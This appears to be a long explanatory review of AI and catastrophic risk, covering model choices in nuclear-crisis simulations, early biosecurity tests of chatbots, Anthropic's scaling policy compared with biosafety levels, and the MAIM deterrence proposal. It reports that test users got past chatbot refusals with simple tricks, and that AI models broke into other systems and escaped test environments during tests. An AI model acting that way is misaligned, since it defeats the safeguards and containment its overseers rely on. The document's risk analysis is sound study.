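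In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. A model's five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sound strategy, since real nuclear doctrines differ.

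The gap between Payne's high rates of nuclear use and these low ones comes partly from how nuclear use was counted. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a single nuclear strike was enough for a game to count. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27% of such games. Payne's rates are still two or three times that, so the competition itself probably contributed. His models faced an opponent who was also escalating, they could lose, and earlier moves shaped later ones, whereas Jensen and colleagues' models answered a single question with no later turns.

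RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports calmer simulations, in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and tended to occur when a side was about to lose a conventional war. The author had found the same pattern in exercises with people. These results fit GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline and suggest that the models may partly be repeating patterns in human strategic thinking.

These findings don't show how often real leaders would escalate on a model's advice. Payne's games and the benchmark had no human players for comparison, and the results hold only for the model versions tested. The instability is the more useful warning, because an adviser who recommends a nuclear threat after reading a report once and restraint after reading it again is a poor guide in a crisis, whichever answer is better.

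### Nuclear AI in 2026

By 2026 nuclear experts were treating AI as a serious subject, but using it in nuclear operations was still not a high priority for the Pentagon. In a June interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence, other operations and office work. Some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3. In March the commander of US nuclear forces had sounded more enthusiastic, calling AI integral to his command's mission. He was talking about analyzing large streams of data, so the two accounts are compatible if AI is being adopted more for tasks surrounding the launch decision than for the decision itself.

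According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed state to look for the resulting problems through fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of everything that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe for AI. Williams also doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments they have no time to question.

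Williams observes that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials do not understand the models. An AI specialist could explain why software trained on simulations might fail, but would have had little reason to know that a first strike with only five missiles is implausible, or that a state afraid of losing its arsenal has the strongest motive to automate. Nuclear experts also knew that a modest statement could be worth having if rivals would repeat it. They still had to learn how the models work. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes how the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, took the first participants in its AI and nuclear policy training program to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week to learn this.

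Turning the pledge into something other states can check is much harder. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that translate the principle into operational safeguards. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban on automated launch, which each signatory would also write into its own law. But they concede that verification might be impossible, because no state would show its launch software to an enemy who could search it for weaknesses. They think a formal promise would still give states more to lose by cheating.

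Other proposals do not deal with the software itself. Horowitz suggests an agreement to share information about incidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, asks for more time to decide and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders could not easily confirm these measures either, but each government could test them itself, for instance by including false alarms in exercises and counting how often its officers overrule the machine.

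## 2022 to 2024: biosecurity experts start testing AI models

From early 2023, biosecurity experts tested GPT-4, early versions of Claude and other models of the time by asking them questions directly, whereas nuclear experts had to simulate crises to see what AI might do in one. Later models have far surpassed these early models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the arguments over how to interpret them have stayed relevant for longer.

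### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The first demonstration to attract wide attention came from chemistry and did not involve a chatbot. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to propose molecules that might work as drugs, and its software normally marked down any that looked toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that the company's scientists changed the software to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

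Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the paper, studies biological threats at King's College London. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. That seems fair, since the company's scientists had not considered such misuse. But they made none of the molecules, and a high toxicity score is only a prediction. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) added that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who cannot make the known agents gains little from a list of new ones.

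### The classroom and the black box

Chatbots raised a different worry, that they could help people without training cause harm in ways experts already knew about. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether GPT-4 and other chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named viruses that experts also consider threatening, pointed to published methods and explained how scientists obtain materials. They sometimes refused to help, but the groups usually got around this with simple tricks. The chatbots also missed an essential requirement for one of the viruses.

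Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise was far too limited to support this conclusion. No group worked with a search engine alone, so there was no way to tell what the chatbots had added, and nobody tried any laboratory work. The participants had also heard experts discuss biological risks beforehand. Soice and colleagues disclosed most of these limits in their methods section, where they described a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. The paper's more lasting contribution was its proposal that outside specialists test models for catastrophic biological risks before release.

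Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had already begun similar work in February 2023 with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy led by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Casagrande later explained the method to senators in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). His team wrote several dozen questions on critical gaps in knowledge along the whole path to a biological weapon and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once.

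Older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and that models might truly help an attacker a year later.

In April 2023 he took his concerns to White House staff. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) recounts that he brought a small black box of test tubes holding ingredients for a pathogen that a chatbot had suggested. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT professor who conceived the classroom exercise, had bought the synthetic DNA for him. The contents could not infect anyone without skilled laboratory work.

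*Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, dismissed the box as a way to fool non-scientists and suggested that a university library would help a weapon maker more than ChatGPT. The first criticism is partly right. The box showed that an MIT professor, whom a supplier has good reason to trust, could easily buy the materials, but it didn't show how hard the remaining work would be.

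Casagrande told the senators that his tests could not show whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library. Answering that question required a comparison group.

### RAND compares attack plans

RAND, an American research organization, ran the first of two controlled studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND recruited 15 teams of researchers to play attackers and write a plan on paper. The main comparison used 12 teams of three, usually including someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

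Experts in biology and security then rated how feasible each plan was, from 1 for unworkable to 9 for flawless. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into one score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalizes a plan with one weak half. Two ratings of 3 give a viability of 3, while a 5 and a 1 give 2.2.

| Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|
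| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 |
| Internet and chatbot A (4 teams) | 3.64 |
| Internet and chatbot B (4 teams) | 2.96 |
| Chatbot, but little experience with biology or chatbots (2 extra teams) | 1.69 |
| Chatbot, with experts at getting around its safeguards (1 extra team) | 5.24 |

In the main comparison, plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than those made without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the 15 plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

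The extra teams' results suggest that who was on a team mattered more than the chatbot. The highest-scoring team had no background in biology but did well by reading the scientific literature carefully. Its skill at getting around safeguards turned out not to matter. Its score is somewhat inflated because its plan did not go through the judges' final discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

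Chatbot A refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google. The study tested models with their safeguards in place, so it provides little evidence of what the same models could have done without them.

In December 2023, before the results were published, Casagrande, whose firm worked with RAND on the study, told the senators that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side significantly better. In the published results, teams with chatbot A scored 0.88 points higher on that side than teams with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teams with chatbot B scored lower than the internet-only teams.

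### OpenAI tests 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared the same month as RAND's report. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

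On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It didn't save time or lead to more inventive answers. None of the gains was statistically significant.

That last result depends on the threshold for significance. OpenAI compared the groups on many tasks and measures, and with enough comparisons some will look significant by luck, so it required stronger evidence from each. If it had tested only total accuracy, the gain would have passed the usual test. OpenAI argued that, for an early warning system, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This is sensible, but choosing the one favourable measure after seeing the results is a common way to find effects that don't exist. The study is best read as weak evidence of a small gain.

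The experts' larger gain could come from their training, the lack of safeguards in their model or both. They used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent time working around its refusals.

### What a null result on planning can show

Neither study could rule out a modest effect. RAND's could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on its nine-point scale. OpenAI's had 25 people in each arm, and the company acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

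A bigger study of planning would still have left out the laboratory. The simplest version of the problem has two steps:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying it out

In an invented example, 40% of attackers can write a workable plan and 1% of those can carry it out, so 0.4% succeed. A chatbot that didn't improve the plans but tripled the success rate in the laboratory would raise that to 1.2%, yet a study of planning would find no effect. Such a study could also overstate the risk, because a chatbot that doubled the number of workable plans would add no danger if nobody could do the laboratory work.

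In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) criticized RAND for announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor when its study had tested only the ability to write a plan. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, writing that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk and that they did not know how far attack planning was beyond the models' abilities.

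### Skill that texts do not convey

OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, but biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among about 210,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, with an average of 0.25 deaths per biological attack. Something other than a lack of information seemed to be holding attackers back.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a weapons scholar at George Mason University, argued that weapons programs depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists gain at the bench and from one another and seldom write down. They also depend on an organization in which specialists can share that skill. By her account, even well-funded states struggled, and a group with all the right papers could still fail. If she is right, a chatbot trained on text would mostly give attackers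 written information they could already get.

The main reply was that some of what looks like a lack of skill is a lack of explanation. A chatbot cannot give someone hands-on practice, but it can mention a variable that the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink cited one suggested reason for Aum Shinrikyo's failure, that its lead scientist did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot could have explained the difference.

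Gryphon's tests partly supported this reply. One of Casagrande's colleagues, a former postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could solve common problems in working with the virus as well as a postdoctoral researcher could. But the colleague knew which questions to ask and could recognize a wrong answer. A beginner might be unable to describe what had gone wrong, let alone recognize a fabricated answer.

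OpenAI tried to measure this kind of help by grading whether answers contained the unwritten details that a procedure needs. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.82 points higher and students 0.41 points higher, but again neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI cautioned that people using the model may have scored higher only because they wrote more down. Someone who can list the right details may also still be unable to carry out the procedure.

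So both sides were arguing without laboratory evidence. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing in July 2024 how well GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. Results from larger laboratory trials came only after 2024. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had the stronger case at the time because she relied on the record of real programs, but none of those programs had an adviser that could answer questions at any hour.

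### The executive order and the demand for testers

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six months after Casagrande's visit and before either controlled study was out. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* credits the briefing with alerting officials to the danger. The briefing was not the only influence, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the Senate a similar warning in July.

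Besides its rules on synthetic DNA, the order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they had tested them, including for their ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons. Developers did not have to publish the results. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order therefore covered large biological design tools, although both controlled studies tested only language models.

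The evidence at that point consisted of demonstrations, which could show that a danger was conceivable but not how large it was. That evidence was too weak to justify banning models. Requiring companies to report their tests was more proportionate, because the debate lacked better tests.

Officials and experts often spoke with more confidence than the evidence allowed. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes a warning by Kamala Harris, then the vice president, that biological weapons made with the help of AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more measured before the Senate in November 2023. He said that models could help people recreate dangerous viruses or design new ones "now or in the foreseeable future", without specifying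 whether they already could.

Biosecurity groups also began publishing on AI. In October 2023, Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on how AI might assist the development of biological weapons. OpenAI drew on the report and on Sandbrink when it decided to test access to known threats rather than the invention of new ones. By April 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative and two other organizations were jointly advising a US commission on AI and biology.

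The AI companies needed people who could write the tests. OpenAI closed its report on the 100 participants by advertising jobs on its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. Anthropic had Gryphon gather more than 20 biosecurity experts to decide which kinds of misuse its models should refuse to help with. The companies could not easily have done this work themselves, because it takes someone who has worked with dangerous viruses to judge whether a model's answer would help someone misuse them.

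Very few people did this work at first. Gryphon tested Claude for Anthropic, supplied two of RAND's eight judges, and wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Its head, Casagrande, also briefed the White House. Much of the early evidence therefore reflected one firm's view of which knowledge matters, and AI companies were among that firm's clients. The findings don't look slanted in the companies' favour, since Casagrande was more alarmed than most outsiders, but the test questions had to stay secret, so independent groups had little chance to check the tests.

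In a June 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could make it easier to plan and carry out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The department was also concerned that each company tested its models differently. One of its officials told FedScoop that the companies all wanted to do a good job but were not quite sure how.

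Researchers still had no settled method at the end of 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published that December, found that the research was young and often speculative, and that the models then available did not appear to pose an immediate risk.

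## From 2023: biosafety rules as models for governing AI

Testing a model is only useful if somebody has decided what to do about a bad result. Biologists had worked on a similar problem for fifty years, and AI companies borrowed from them. The clearest case is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) published in September 2023, whose AI Safety Levels are modelled "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. Other AI rules resemble the review of dual-use research, lists of controlled pathogens, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering and the reporting of laboratory accidents, though it is harder to show that anybody copied those.

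### Biosafety levels

Each of the four US biosafety levels is a set of practices, equipment and building features. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for microbes that cause disease and pose a moderate risk to laboratory staff, such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply.

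Before work starts in a level 3 laboratory, engineers check that air flows inward from the corridor, so microbes do not drift out. Staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors and open their samples only inside ventilated cabinets. The scientist in charge assesses the risks of the planned experiments and trains the staff. If the work involves genetic engineering and the institution gets money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, a biosafety committee must also approve it. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

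The government watches laboratories more closely if they hold any of the several dozen pathogens and toxins on its list of "select agents", such as the anthrax bacterium. These laboratories must register, the FBI checks everyone with access, and federal inspectors visit.

Breaking these rules can be expensive. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a bacterium then on the list, and the university did not report it. When the infection came to light in 2007, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted all the university's work on listed agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. For most other work, the main sanction is that the NIH can withhold funding.

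### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's level 1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2, where Anthropic placed its own Claude 2, was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to be useful. A model reached level 3 if it provided uplift, meaning that it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

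Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would put security in place to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone could use to run the model. Terrorists and criminals should be unlikely to be able to steal them, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. Anthropic would release the model only if leading experts tried for at least many dozens of hours per subject to get help with causing a catastrophe from it, and failed. It would also scan for misuse and might reserve some capabilities for vetted researchers, an early form of managed access.

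A model can pass a danger threshold between two tests, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set the alarm a factor of six below the level it worried about:

smallest margin when the alarm sounds = 6 / 4 = 1.5

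A model just short of the alarm at one test could be up to four times past it at the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger. This only works if somebody can tell how far away the danger is, and nobody had an instrument for that like the gauge a laboratory uses to check its airflow. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin, and its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

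### Who checks, and what happens on a breach

The table compares the two systems at level 3, along with the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026).

| | Biosafety level 3 | AI Safety Level 3 in 2023 | Anthropic's policy in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work begins | Risk assessment, verified airflow, trained staff; committee approval for NIH-covered genetic engineering | Protection of the weights before training; failed attempts by experts to misuse the model before release | Existing level 3 protections stay; regular public reports give the reasons for going ahead |
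| Who checks | The institution's own staff and committee; federal inspectors for listed agents | A company officer, who reports to the board and a trust | The same, plus a roughly yearly outside check of procedures and, in some cases, outside review of a risk report |
| On a breach | Reports to the NIH, loss of funding; for listed agents also suspension, fines or prosecution | The company pauses training, locks down the weights or halts sales to new customers | The company investigates and corrects the breach, and tells the board if it is serious |

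Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the 2023 policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint company directors, but it is part of Anthropic's own governance. The first-year review found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and doubled the interval between tests to six months, because the old one had rushed its teams. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but a laboratory that missed a federal deadline could not extend the deadline itself.

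Outside checks have since grown. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR described its access as unprecedented, but that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

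Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report if the trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. That threshold became harder to interpret in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing stating that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet it.

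### Where the analogy is weak

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, and the owner cannot get the copy back. Pathogens pose a somewhat similar problem, since a released pathogen multiplies and skilled people can rebuild some viruses from a published genome. Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents, so the level 3 protection of weights is more like the security rules for select agents.

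The bigger difference is that AI developers offer their models to millions of customers, which laboratories don't do with pathogens. Biosafety levels have no stage like a product release, so Anthropic had to add one. The resulting system also works poorly for models whose weights are published. Anthropic thought it might be difficult or impossible for these models to pass the level 3 release tests, because users can remove the safeguards.

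The comparison with a sealed room now fits better in one respect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* recounts that by late 2026, AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A model escaping its test environment is fairly similar to a laboratory leak, and developers can contain models with the same practices, such as using several independent barriers and regularly checking that the barriers hold.

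Anthropic conceded from the start that the comparison had another weakness, since the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each level before training models at the level below. But biologists also face unknowns. In early 2020 they grew the new coronavirus under level 3 conditions before they knew how deadly it was. Anthropic was similarly cautious in May 2025, when it applied its own level 3 to a model without having established that the model needed it.

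The third weakness is that biosafety rules themselves have gaps. The US biosafety levels are guidance, which becomes binding mainly through grants and the rules on listed agents. A privately funded laboratory that works with unlisted microbes can escape both. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office warned that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Holding AI companies to "the same rules as biologists" may therefore demand less of them than supporters of the idea expect.

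Defenders of the biosafety model can accept all this and still see voluntary rules as a useful start. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes Anthropic as hoping that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform AI laws. Biosafety rules developed in roughly this way, starting as an agreement among scientists and later becoming a condition of their funding.

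### Reviews and lists

The history of dual-use research review suggests that institutions should look for risks before experiments are finished. By 2011, two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked them to withhold the details, then in 2012 recommended publishing revised papers. This debate over publication took place after the viruses had been made. The government responded with a policy requiring institutions to look for such risks in planned and ongoing projects, and has changed the rules several times since, most recently in July 2026.

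A review just before an AI model's release comes just as late, because the company has already finished training the model and its employees may have used it for months. Anthropic's 2023 plan to test during training was better in this respect. According to Scripps News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for stronger risk assessments that cover models used only inside companies.

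A different problem with lists of pathogens is that unlisted ones can also pose a danger. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was not a select agent when Canadian scientists announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt it from DNA bought by mail. Still, a laboratory can find out whether a sample is on the list.

AI developers list capabilities instead, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. To check a model against such a list, testers must get it to show each capability, and if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough. The lists also keep changing. Anthropic's began with two entries, catastrophic misuse and self-replication. In 2024 the company made self-replication only a trigger for further testing and added the automation of AI research. In 2025 it added help for state weapons programs. By July 2026 it distinguished known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones,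 and defined the threshold for novel weapons by whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

A list that never changed would be worse than one rewritten this often, though so much rewriting could be a sign of weak commitment. In the 2020 edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, WHO also moved away from fixed levels and asked laboratories to choose most of their controls through risk assessment.

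### Asilomar and the calls for a pause

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the halt with a rule that riskier experiments needed stronger containment, including bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants, with four levels of physical containment that were forerunners of today's biosafety levels.

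The Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for a conference on AI principles in 2017. In March 2023 it published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited earlier restraint in biology, such as over human cloning. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading AI company paused.

Berg had an easier task. He was asking a small profession to put off specific experiments until a meeting a few months away, and most of its members depended on public grants and had nothing to sell. AI companies had customers, investors and rivals. Even Asilomar restrained only those willing to follow its rules. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a program to use the new methods for weapons. The meeting left biological weapons off its agenda. Some people have looked instead to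 nuclear arms control as a model for handling rivalry between states.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a conditional pause. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would stop training or delay release until the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem. According to this argument, the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so if the careful ones stopped, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances.

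A biologist could not use this argument, because each laboratory adds to the total risk of a leak. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the combined risk is about 2%, and stopping work at one halves it whatever the other does. Misuse of AI can work differently, because someone who can choose between two equally capable models loses little when one company withdraws its own. The argument is weaker for harm that a model causes by itself, such as sabotaging work inside the company that trained it, because those risks add up much as leaks do. In 2023 Anthropic had rejected the comparison with rivals altogether, writing that dangerous models elsewhere would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

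Version 3 also replaced fixed lists of future safeguards, which Anthropic had come to find "overly rigid", with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low. This draws more on the safety case than on biosafety levels. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, which engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation make before they operate it. It suits a technology that changes quickly, but someone must be able to reject it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

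In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make later promises harder to believe. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not matched.

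Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's 30 November announcement as the sequel to his September call for a slowdown. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei presented the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The company could therefore pause without a pledge, but outsiders had no rule for predicting when it would pause or judging when it should resume.

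### Incident reports and the law

Institutions that receive NIH funding must report serious accidents and violations involving genetic engineering, usually within 30 days and in some cases immediately. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. But the United States has no general requirement to report laboratory infections, and as Texas A&M showed, an institution that fears punishment has a reason not to report them.

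Anthropic's 2023 policy included sharing information about incidents with other AI companies at level 3. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

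Biology seems to have influenced these laws indirectly. Thezvi notes that Anthropic counts the laws among the successes of its Responsible Scaling Policy because they made company safety frameworks a legal requirement. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, somewhat as the NIH can penalize a laboratory that ignores NIH guidelines. But the developer writes the framework itself, and Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Little suggests that legislators had laboratory rules in mind when they set the reporting deadlines, and other industries, such as aviation, also report accidents.

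### What biosecurity specialists contributed

The evidence that biosecurity and nuclear experts were personally involved is clearer for the tests than for the rules around them. Anthropic credited the general idea of a responsible scaling policy to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group founded by Paul Christiano, and thanked the center's testing team, which later became METR, for substantial advice. It consulted RAND researchers about protecting model weights, the subject of a report they were writing. People who worked on AI could read about biosafety levels and borrow the structure without a biologist's help.

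Biosecurity experts had more say in what should trigger the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would determine the biological threats and dangerous capabilities "in consultation with a number of world-class biosecurity experts" (not named in the main text), and that outside experts were helping to develop the tests. It described this as a more systematic version of its earlier testing, for which it had hired Casagrande's firm. By 2026, its threshold for novel weapons listed the stages of a weapons program, from designing an agent to spreading it, the kind of distinction weapons specialists make.

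Biosafety officers, who run committees and inspect laboratories, are much harder to find in the record. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers include experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, independence from the company and willingness to be candid, but not experience in running safety inspections.

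## From 2025: nuclear deterrence and arms control applied to the AI race

Biosafety rules bind laboratories within one country, so they offer little help with a rival state that refuses to slow down, a problem nuclear strategists have studied since the 1940s. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied the strategists' central idea, deterrence, to AI. It proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt had led the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. Most of the deterrence specialists who joined the debate criticized the proposal.

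### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it could develop weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on a promise never to do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of its system. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rivals would see their survival at stake either way and try to stop the state from building it.

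Hendrycks and colleagues also think rivals could stop such a project. Training a leading model takes huge above-ground data centers, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. Spies could get into most AI companies through an unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat program. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start it. They therefore describe MAIM as the superpowers' current situation.

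*Superintelligence Strategy* seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this workforce sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of development into a year.

The threatened sabotage escalates in stages. States begin with espionage against a developer's staff and facilities. They then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and then physical attacks on the same targets. In the last stage, a state attacks many data centers at once or threatens things unrelated to AI.

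Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They propose putting large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centers, modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

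### When the threat of sabotage deters

A simple condition shows what the threat has to achieve:

chance of detection × chance of successful sabotage × loss > gain from racing

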